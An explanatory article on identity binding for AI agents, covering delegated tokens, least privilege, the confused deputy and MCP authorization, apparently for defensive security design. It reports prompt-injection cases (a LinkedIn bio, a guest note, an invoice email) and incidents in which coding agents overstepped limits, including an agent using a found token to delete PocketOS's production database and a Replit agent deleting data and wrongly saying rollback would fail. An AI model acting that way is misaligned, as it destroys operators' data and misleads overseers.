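# Identity binding for AI agents: human initiators, scoped permissions and resource identifiers the model does not choose

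## How an agent comes to act with someone's authority

Identity binding is a set of practices for controlling AI agents in business software. It ties each action of an agent to the person and the customer organization the agent is working for, limits the action to what the task needs, and prevents the language model's output from determining whose data the action touches. An agent is software in which a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a function that looks up a record or pays out money. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists an agent's usual parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

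An agent's right to act comes from a credential, not from any of those parts. A credential is a password, key or signed statement that another system accepts as proof of who is calling. What the agent can do therefore depends largely on which credential it presents and who chose it.

Suppose a company sells booking software to hotels and keeps all its customers' data in one system. Each customer organization in such a system is called a tenant. Dana, a clerk at the hotel that is tenant 17, asks the software's agent to refund 180 euros on booking 4471.

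### One refund, step by step

The application, which is ordinary code written by the booking company, puts Dana's sentence into a longer text called the context, together with the company's own instructions and a description of each available tool. Each description gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. The application then sends the context to the model, not to the database.

The model returns more text, which may include a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives a value for each argument. For Dana, the first call might be a lookup, `get_booking`, with the number 4471. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude. The application reads the name and the arguments, runs the matching function, adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model again. With the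 booking record in its context, the model writes a second call, `issue_refund`, with booking 4471 and the amount 180, and the application runs that too. When the model's next reply contains no tool call, the loop stops and Dana reads that her guest has the money.

The model takes no part in the step between the tool call and the database. The refund function must log in to the booking database, using a credential that the application holds. Anthropic explains that the model receives only the tool's description and the result, never the code in between. The database receives a query and a credential but not Dana's sentence, and whether the refund goes through depends on the rights attached to the credential.

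The model, by contrast, copies the values 4471 and 180 from what Dana typed, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees that it copies them correctly. If the tool's description also asks for a tenant number, the model generates the "17" as text too.

### Who is calling, and with what rights

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. Dana authenticates when she signs in with her password. Her authorization determines whether she may then issue refunds, and a trainee with an equally valid password might not be allowed to.

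A principal is anyone or anything that can hold rights. In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder describe the principal as "the unit of accountability". Dana is a principal, and so is the agent if the company registers it as one. Dana is also the initiator, the human whose request caused the agent to act.

After Dana signs in, her browser sends a token with each request instead of her password. A token is a short-lived credential that identifies the caller and lists what the caller may do, usually signed so that tampering can be detected. Dana's might identify her as Dana of tenant 17, allow her to read bookings and issue refunds, and expire in thirty minutes. Each permission listed in the token is a scope.

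A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. The booking company's nightly invoicing job runs under one that can access every tenant's data, because the job bills every tenant. The quickest way to build Dana's agent would be to let it use the same account. But if fifty clerks at a dozen hotels then worked through that agent, the account would become what Saltzer and Schroeder called a protection group, a principal that several individuals use, and only the group could be held accountable for what the agent did.

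The bookings of two hotels, tenant 17 and tenant 18, may sit in the same table, with a column for the tenant number. In that case, only software keeps one hotel from reading the other's guest list.

An agent that does not use a service account can draw on Dana's own authority, by impersonation or by delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for trading one token for another, distinguishes the two. Under impersonation, the agent presents Dana's own credential and the database cannot tell them apart, so the log shows Dana refunding 180 euros whether she clicked the button or the agent made the call. The standard still allows impersonation to be limited in scope or time, or even to a single use. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and presents a credential that names both parties, so the log can show the agent acting for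 Dana.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles for protecting information, two of which appear in nearly all later writing on agents. Least privilege requires every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since an accident or error can only do what the privileges allow. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

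In their own example, an airline lets a reservation agent make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but may withhold the right to print the whole list, so that a police request for a passenger list reaches the proper level of management. Dana likewise needs to refund a booking whose number she has, and does not need to export every booking at the hotel. An AI agent working on her refund does not need to do that either, or most of the other things Dana can do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses the term task grant for the part of a user's authority that passes to an agent under stated conditions. Dana's task grant might cover one refund of up to 180 euros on booking 4471 within the next ten minutes.

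Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. For example, if the hotel takes away Dana's refund rights at noon, the result of an eleven o'clock check is out of date.

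Both rules are harder to follow with agents than with the programs of 1975. Dana states a goal and the agent chooses how to meet it. It could refund the guest's card or issue credit for another stay, and these need different permissions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need to take. Complete mediation is harder because a call can have side effects. A refund may also trigger an email to the guest and an entry in the accounts. Zhou and Zhang also warn against treating the tool list as a list of permissions. It shows which tools the agent can call, but not whether a particular call is allowed for a particular user.

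Beyond least privilege, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A tool for paying out money is hard to fit within that limit.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

A program can hold only legitimate rights and still use them to do harm on behalf of someone who lacks them. The standard account of how this happens is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It tells what Hardy called "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

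Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used, and it wrote these to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. Ordinary customers had no right to write there, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

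That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

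Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and each new one would require another change to the compiler. The code for writing debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler the license.

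He concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. The license covered the statistics, and the customer's own rights should have covered the debugging output, but a request to open a file did not indicate which of the two it relied on. A confused deputy, as the term is now used, is a program that someone leads into using its legitimate authority for a party not entitled to it. Tymshare first tried a new system call that let a program "switch hats", that is, state which authority it was using to open a file. Under the customer's authority, the request for the billing file would then properly fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protecting.

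Hardy came to favour capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorizes whoever holds it to write to that file. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the destination instead of typing a file name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass, so the compiler would not need a list of forbidden names.

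By 1988 Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, the vendor of KeyKOS, an operating system based on capabilities, so his claim that such systems were usually smaller than their rivals was not neutral. He also conceded that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes suffered more from the combined drawbacks than they gained. Companies that fit agents to existing software, with its accounts and access lists, face much the same risk.

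His analysis applies to agents with little change. In the agencies' guide, an organization gives a software-update agent write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The security firm Quarkslab places the deputy one step later, in the tool that carries out the model's request with rights the user lacks. In Dana's case, that tool is the refund function. "Booking 4471" in her sentence is only a name, like the one the Tymshare customer supplied, and the right to act on it comes from somewhere else.

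### What a language model changes

Hardy's compiler kept the customer's file name separate from its own instructions, but a language model receives everything as one stream of text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares this with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a form field. Programmers learned to stop this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine never treats the data as a command. A model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whether that text came from the developer, from Dana or from a stranger.

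In prompt injection, someone places text where a model will read it in order to change what the model does. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* describes a harmless case. A software developer, tired of automated messages from recruiters, added an instruction to his profile telling any AI that read it to address him as "My Lord" and use the English of the year 900. A recruiter's message later opened with "My Lord Arthur" and described the vacancy in something like Old English. The developer had only written text that the recruiter's software would collect, without having an account on the recruiter's system or breaking into anything.

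Booking records also contain text from outsiders, such as guests' special requests. When Dana's agent looks up booking 4471, whatever the guest wrote there enters the context beside Dana's sentence. Developers can mark such text as data or train models to give it less weight. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder but doubts they will ever stop them all, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He bases this on how the models work, not on a measured failure rate. His argument implies that an application that acts on a model's output should be safe even if an attacker could call its tools directly.

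The other change is that an agent's behavior varies. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, partly because the software usually draws each token at random from a set of likely ones. Dana's request might lead to a lookup by booking number on Monday and, on Tuesday, to a search by guest name that also brings up three other people's records. They conclude that a credential can verify an agent's identity without guaranteeing its behavior. A reviewer can't predict that behavior by reading the code in advance, either. Zhou and Zhang explain that programmers of conventional systems fix in code which component calls which, whereas an agent's sequence of calls takes shape at run time from text that mixes instructions with outside content. With patience, someone at Tymshare could have listed every place where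 the compiler wrote to a file, but no such list exists for Dana's agent.

### For whom, what, and to which resource

Nobody can vouch for an agent's next tool call in advance, so the surrounding system has to determine three things each time a call arrives: who the agent is acting for, what it may do for that person, and which resource it may act on. For the refund, the agent is acting for Dana at tenant 17 and may make one payment of up to 180 euros on booking 4471 in that hotel's records.

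A system can fail by getting just one of these wrong: the human initiator, the scope of permissions or the resource identifier. An agent using the shared service account may refund the correct sum on the correct booking but leave a log that doesn't identify any human. A token may identify Dana but carry all of her rights, so a stray instruction in a guest's note could also lead the agent to change room prices. Or the credential may identify Dana and permit only a single refund of 180 euros, but the model writes booking 4417 instead of 4471. If booking 4417 belongs to tenant 18 and the refund function checks only the scope and the amount, the system charges the refund to another hotel.

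Dana's sign-in established who she was and which hotel she worked for before she typed anything to the agent, so the model only had to supply the booking number and the amount, which it took from her sentence.

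## What goes wrong when an agent runs as an anonymous super-user

If the booking company let Dana's agent use the nightly invoicing job's account, her refund would go through on the first try, but so would almost anything else the model wrote into a tool call.

### Why teams hand over a powerful credential

Reusing an existing account is quick, mainly because nobody has to do the difficult work of deciding which permissions the agent needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that a fixed set of permissions large enough for every task an agent supports will often exceed what any one task requires, while a tighter set causes friction as the agent works. Its example is GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. If a developer connects an agent using an older type of access token that covers code repositories, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can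 make changes, in every repository the developer can access.

The same temptation exists in products for people who don't write code. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an employee, called the maker, builds an agent, connects it to company systems and may let it log in with the maker's own credentials. Everyone who uses the agent then inherits the maker's permissions. Microsoft (2026) explains that makers may allow this for convenience during testing, partly because some tools default to it, and that the agent keeps those permissions after it is published.

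Administrators can forbid shared credentials, which work without a user present. But Microsoft warns that scheduled and background agents will then fail, because each tool call will need a signed-in user. A company can still assign a responsible person to these runs, though this takes more design work than reusing a password.

### Reach, damage and the log

Suppose a trainee at Dana's hotel has no right to issue refunds. If the trainee asks the agent for one, the database checks the rights of the invoicing account, and the refund goes through. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines Hardy's confused deputy as a case where an agent accesses a resource for a user, and the agent is permitted to access that resource but the user is not. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent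 has access because it also performs administrative tasks, so the employee can get the salaries without tricking the model or knowing anything about security.

Giving the agent a pool of individual users' credentials does not fully solve the problem. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examines agents that keep several people's credentials in one long-term memory. While working for a user called Bob, such an agent may retrieve another user Alice's airline login and change her flight instead of his. In the experiments, this happened mainly when the memory held no credential of Bob's for the app and only one of someone else's, worded as if it were the user's. Misuse nearly disappeared when Bob's credential was also there, so the safety of Alice's account depends largely on whether Bob has saved his own login.

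A powerful credential also increases the damage that a mistake or prompt injection can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an example. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without telling it that the original task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It can verify the credential but cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email. Similarly, a guest's note on booking 4471 could lead Dana's agent to issue refunds at any hotel in the system.

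Afterwards, the log would show that the invoicing account had made the refunds. *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026), by Auth0, which sells identity software, calls such an entry "almost no information at all". Auth0 adds that a company can't cut off a single run of the agent without revoking the whole account. Stopping Dana's agent would also stop the invoices.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent destroyed the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

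The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed a Railway token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. He didn't know that it was valid for every operation in Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send Railway instructions.

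The agent sent one request to delete a volume, giving the volume's identifier, and Railway's API deleted it without requiring confirmation. The volume belonged to the production environment, the live system that customers depend on. The deletion took nine seconds by Crane's count and removed both the database and the volume's backups.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

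Published accounts disagree about the date and the outcome. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Crane's account, posted that Saturday, places the deletion on the previous afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of April 23. The database entry ends with the old backup and weeks of reconstruction ahead, which was the situation when Crane wrote, but the data was later recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the data was restored 30 minutes after the two men made contact. In Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms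 that the customer has all its data again. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

### Which of the failures identity binding would have stopped

Several things had to go wrong at once, and identity binding most directly addresses one of them, the token's broad access. Crane complained that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replied that there were narrower types, limited to a single workspace or project, and that this token was the broadest type, which covers the whole account. He conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

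Both have a point. Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, lists tokens limited to an account, a workspace or one environment of a project, but none limited to particular operations, so a customer still can't create a token that only manages domains. A token for the staging environment couldn't have deleted the production volume. But if Crane's domains belonged to the production environment, even the narrowest token that could manage them would probably have allowed the deletion.

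With identity binding, the agent would have held a task grant that identified the developer it was working for and covered only the staging task. This alone would not have saved the database, because the agent used a token it had found instead of one issued for its task, and Railway's API accepts a valid token from anyone who presents it. PocketOS would also have had to keep broader tokens out of files the agent could read, or Railway would have had to check that the caller was the party it had issued the token to.

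The agent also appears to have guessed what the volume was for. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model generates such an explanation after the event, and it may not reflect what produced the action. This one fits the facts, though, because the agent supplied the identifier and nobody verified it. With identity binding, the agent would still have guessed wrong, but a server that compared the volume's environment with the one in the task grant would have refused the request.

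The missing confirmation is a separate matter. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API deleted immediately. An employee explained this difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), to a customer who had lost a volume on April 13. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Unlike identity binding, such a delay protects customers even when the caller is authorized to delete. Identity binding also would not have stopped customers from losing their backups together with their data.

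The agent's instructions at PocketOS included rules against destructive commands, which Crane describes as advisory. The rules had no effect on the request once it reached Railway. According to Abdelwahab, the API handled the request as it would have handled a typed command or a routine deployment script.

Railway's documentation also shows how a credential that isn't tied to a person bypasses access rules written for people. Administrators can put staff into groups that see only certain projects. But according to *Access groups*, a workspace token represents the whole workspace and not any member of staff. The group rules therefore don't apply to it, and it opens every project. Railway tells customers to share a workspace token only with people they would make administrators.

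### When the agent borrows an operator's rights

An agent can do similar damage with the rights of a known employee. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let its Kiro coding agent change a system that customers use to examine their costs. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the system was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not require the usual approval from a second person.

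Amazon disputes the interpretation. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so the two sides largely agree about the access. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted the environment by hand. But an agent searching for a way to finish a task may try whatever works, including excess permissions that a person might hold for years without using. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

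Replit, which sells an AI agent that builds software for its customers, had a comparable failure in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted production data belonging to a customer, Jason Lemkin, then told him that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and the company began separating development and production databases automatically. The agent needed a limit on which database it could touch. Better records of who had started it would not have helped, since Lemkin had a right to both databases.

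In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described another such case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season.

### How common shared credentials are

Most figures on this come from surveys that vendors paid for. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) draws on 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, financed the survey and helped write the questions. Sixty-eight percent of organizations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Forty-three percent used shared service accounts for agents, and 31 percent let agents operate under human users' identities. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent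 access?* adds that 36 percent gave the agent its own identity. These last three figures overlap because an organization can use more than one approach.

A second report from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) is based on 285 survey responses from September and October 2025. Strata Identity, another seller of identity products, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Of the respondents, 44 percent used or planned to use static API keys, which are long-lived secrets that a program presents with each request. Only 28 percent could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all their environments. Strata reports the 44 percent as current use, leaving out the mention of plans, and adds that 35 percent relied on shared service accounts. Because the samples are small and the sponsors have a commercial interest in the results, the surveys support little more than the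 conclusion that shared accounts are common.

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University and Central South University found 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to outside services. Of these, 40.55 percent required no authentication, 29 percent accepted a static token or key, and 30.45 percent used OAuth, which lets users grant an application access to their accounts.

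These numbers don't measure risk directly, because most of the open servers the team sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, and static keys often serve single-user setups. But one open server, intended for internal use, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

### Where a service account is the right choice

Some jobs don't run on behalf of any user, so they need their own accounts. For example, no clerk has the authority to bill every hotel, and running the invoicing job under an employee's login would attribute thousands of actions to an employee who never requested them.

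Auth0 criticizes the use of service accounts for agents, but grants that they are safe in conventional software, partly because the code that uses them is fixed. An auditor can read an invoicing program and see that it only creates invoices, even if its account could do more. Nobody can audit an agent that way, so its credential has to limit what it can do.

The usual objection to service accounts is that companies manage them badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that developers create long-lived credentials, embed them in configuration files and attach standing permissions that nobody reviews. A program can have its own account without these faults. The same work recommends giving each agent a verifiable identity with credentials that last minutes and renew automatically.

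*Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the default service account for an agent deployed on Google's agent-building platform could read every file stored in the customer's project. Google advised replacing it with a dedicated service account that has only the permissions the agent needs.

The booking company could follow this advice for an agent that looks for duplicate invoices each night. The agent's account would let it read invoices and flag them for review, but not issue refunds or change bookings. If only this agent used the account, a log entry would identify the agent, and the company could disable the account without interrupting other work. The company could also make one employee responsible for the account. But if Dana asked the agent to refund a guest, it would need her authority for that task, because the account's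 rights don't indicate what she may do.

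## A token that names both the human and the agent

For Dana's refund, the booking company needs a token that identifies both her and the agent. RFC 8693, the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, describes how to get one. A program gives its existing tokens to an authorization server, the part of a login system that issues tokens, and receives a new one for a particular purpose.

### The exchange, step by step

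When Dana signed in, the application received a token for her. The agent has its own token, which identifies it as the booking company's agent. After the model writes the `issue_refund` call, the application holds it back and sends both tokens to the authorization server. Ordinary code does all of this, and neither token needs to enter the model's context.

The standard calls Dana's token the subject token, because it represents the party the request is for. It calls the agent's token the actor token, because it represents the party that will use the new token. The application also names the scopes it wants and the service where it wants to use the new token, here the booking service.

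The authorization server should first authenticate the application. This step is optional, but according to the standard, skipping it could let anyone who stole Dana's token trade it for others. Next, the server validates both tokens, normally by checking who signed them and whether they have expired. It then decides whether this agent may act for Dana and whether to grant the requested scopes at the requested service. The standard leaves these decisions to whoever runs the server, so two compliant companies can apply very different rules.

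If the server approves the request, it returns a new token and normally states the token's lifetime in seconds. If it grants different scopes from those the application requested, it must list them. The application attaches the new token to the refund call, and the booking service checks the token before it pays out.

From then on, the new token is independent of the old ones. If the hotel later disables Dana's account, the agent's token stays valid until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass on revocations. This is a good reason to keep lifetimes short. In the standard's first worked example, the new token lasts one minute.

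### What the token contains

The new token would typically be a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed list of named fields called claims. Decoded, the one for Dana's refund might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "booking-login",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "booking-agent" },
  "tenant": "17",
  "aud": "booking-service",
  "scope": "bookings:read refunds:issue",
  "exp": 1796465400
}
```

| Claim | Meaning |
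|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The authorization server that signed the token |
| `sub` (subject) | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` (actor) | The agent that is using it |
| `tenant` | The customer organization Dana belongs to |
| `aud` (audience) | The only service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | The kinds of action the token permits |
| `exp` (expiry) | When the token stops working, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 10:10 UTC on December 5, 2026) |

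Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, take the `tenant` claim from an extension to OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, rather than from the token exchange standard. They explain that where one issuer serves many tenants, a user's identifier has to be unique only in combination with the issuer and the tenant. Two hotels may each have a user called "dana", and a service that looked only at `sub` could confuse them. The authorization server copies the tenant value, 17, from Dana's sign-in, so the model does not choose it.

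Until it expires, this token would permit any refund at Dana's hotel, because it does not specify 180 euros or booking 4471. A tighter limit needs more detailed claims than a list of scopes.

For impersonation, the application would send only Dana's token and no actor token. The result could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "booking-login",
  "sub": "dana",
  "tenant": "17",
  "aud": "booking-service",
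  "scope": "bookings:read refunds:issue",
  "exp": 1796465400
}
```

The two tokens permit the same actions for the same length of time, but only the first would let the booking service apply a different rule to agents, such as a refund limit of 200 euros instead of the 500 allowed for clerks.

This only works if the authorization server includes the `act` claim and the booking service reads it. The standard lets the server omit `act` even when the application has sent an actor token. Software that handles JWTs normally ignores claims it does not recognize, so an older service would treat the delegation token as Dana's own. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token. The draft would separate three things that developers tend to confuse: the application's registration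 (`client_id`), the person who authorizes the action (`sub`) and the party that carries it out (the `sub` inside `act`).

An `act` claim can also contain another `act` claim, which is how the standard records a chain of agents.

### Permission to become the actor

The authorization server needs some basis for deciding that this agent may act for Dana. One option is a claim in Dana's own token, `may_act`, which identifies a party that is allowed to become the actor:

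```json
"may_act": { "sub": "booking-agent" }
```

During the exchange, the server compares this name with the one in the actor token. If another program presented Dana's token with its own actor token, the names would differ and the server could refuse. The claim is optional, and a server can keep its own list of permitted agents instead.

`may_act` specifies who may act for Dana, but it has no expiry of its own and sets no limits on the task. The issuer usually writes it when Dana signs in, before she has asked the agent for anything. A successful exchange therefore proves that Dana signed in and that the agent is allowed to act for her, but not that she asked for this refund. If a guest's note led the agent to attempt a second refund while Dana was still signed in, that exchange would also succeed.

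### How the agent proves who it is

The agent's name in the token is only as reliable as the evidence the agent presented to get its actor token. If that evidence was a password from a configuration file, anyone who copied the file could pose as the agent.

Workload identity removes the need for a stored password, because the platform that runs a program, or workload, confirms its identity. SPIFFE, an open standard for this, gives each workload a name within a trust domain, the set of systems under one authority. When the agent requests its identity, a helper program on the same machine checks facts that the agent can't easily fake, such as which system account it runs under and which software image it came from. If these match a registered entry, the helper gives the agent a short-lived certificate or JWT containing the agent's name, and renews it before it expires. The agent can use the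 JWT as its actor token if the authorization server trusts the issuer.

In *AAuth Protocol*, Hardt (2026) objects that SPIFFE and related work operate within one enterprise and don't help an agent that needs services elsewhere. This is slightly too strong, because SPIFFE lets two trust domains recognize each other's workloads if the two organizations arrange it in advance. The limitation doesn't matter for Dana's refund, since the agent and the booking service belong to the same company.

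A second point in the same draft applies inside a company too. An OAuth client identifier covers every copy of an application, so blocking it blocks them all. If each running copy has its own identifier and key, the company can shut down one misbehaving copy and leave the rest running. Several clerks may share a copy, so the token still needs to identify Dana as well as the agent.

### Tying a token to its holder and its destination

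Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares them to cash, because anyone who has one can use it. The Railway token that the coding agent found at PocketOS worked this way.

One remedy is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The application creates a cryptographic key pair and keeps the private key to itself. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each call, the application signs a short statement that includes the request type, the address it is calling, the time and a one-time identifier. The booking service checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint. A thief who copied the token from a log would lack the private key needed to sign the statement.

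Mutual TLS does much the same with certificates. On an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client does too, and the token contains the fingerprint of the client's certificate. Hardt points out that this authenticates the connection instead of each request, and that the authentication is lost when an intermediate server decrypts the traffic. But the same draft recommends mutual TLS between a company's own services, as in Dana's case.

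Both methods protect against a stolen token but not against a misused one. An agent that follows an instruction in a guest's note is still the rightful holder, so its signature is valid. At PocketOS, a bound token would have prevented the deletion only if the private key had been somewhere the agent couldn't read or use it.

The authorization server can also tie a token to one destination. With an extension called resource indicators, the application states which server it intends to call, and the authorization server writes that into the token's `aud` (audience) claim. Suppose Dana's agent also uses an outside service to translate guests' messages. If the agent sent it a token that worked everywhere, the translation company, or anyone who broke into its systems, could use the token to issue refunds. The booking service will refuse a token issued only for the translation service, as long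 as it checks the `aud` claim.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which a great many agents use, makes some of these measures rules. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's development kits. Anthropic created MCP, so it has an interest in showing wide use.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 28 revision, describes what happens when an agent's software first contacts a protected server. If the booking company offered its refund tool this way, the server would reject the first call because it had no token, and reply with the location of its authorization server and, ideally, the scopes the call needs. The agent's software would open a browser window, Dana would sign in and approve, and the software would receive a token to attach to every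 later request. If a later call needed another scope, the server would reject it and name the missing scope, and the software could ask for a broader token.

The agent's software must state which server it wants the token for, and that server must check that the token was issued for it. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, notes that the first rule dates from June 2025 and that developers still often omit both steps.

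Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also prohibits a server from forwarding the token it receives to another service. If the refund tool has to call a payment provider, it needs a separate token from the provider's own authorization server. This stops a token meant for one company from circulating among others. But the rule doesn't require the second token to identify Dana. A refund tool could comply by calling the payment provider through a service account, with a token that doesn't name Dana.

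The revision leaves out a good deal more:

- Authorization is optional, so the many open servers in the Fudan-led survey broke no rule by being open.
- The rules apply to servers reached over the web. Servers that run on the user's own machine take credentials from its settings instead.
- The tokens are bearer tokens. MCP recommends short lifetimes but does not require DPoP or mutual TLS.
- The internal workings of the authorization server are out of scope, and no rule calls for an `act` claim. A compliant token may identify Dana and the application without identifying the agent.

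Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, written about the release candidate, similarly concludes that the changes improve how a client authenticates to a server but leave agent identity, delegation, authorization of each request and audit outside the specification. Tigera sells security products for these gaps, but the final text of the specification supports its conclusion on identity and delegation.

### Agents that cross company boundaries

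Token exchange suits Dana's refund because one company runs the agent, the authorization server and the booking service. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) covers the wider case, in which an agent deals with services that have no record of it. The paper proposes three linked tokens. The first is the ordinary token a user receives at sign-in. The second describes the agent, including its capabilities and limitations. The third, a delegation token, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do for this user.

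They built this on OAuth and OpenID Connect so that existing login systems could adopt it. They also suggested that software could turn a user's plain-language limits into formal access rules that people can inspect. The paper proposes a design and doesn't measure how often this translation would get the limits wrong.

South was also the lead editor of *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper published in October 2025 by the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. It concluded that existing standards serve agents well enough inside one organization's systems when the user is present, but have gaps when agents work across organizations, run unattended for long periods or pass work to other agents. The paper also recommended that agents use explicit delegation instead of impersonating users.

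The identity assertion grant by Parecki and colleagues, which the industry calls Cross-App Access, fills one of these gaps. Suppose Dana's hotel keeps its accounts in software from a different vendor, and the agent has to enter the refund there. Dana signs in to both products through the hotel's identity provider, the service that handles its staff logins. The grant uses that shared provider in four steps:

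1. Dana signs in, and the booking application receives proof of her identity from the provider.
2. The application exchanges this proof at the provider for a signed grant addressed to the accounting vendor's authorization server.
3. The application presents the grant there and receives an access token.
4. The application uses the access token to enter the refund.

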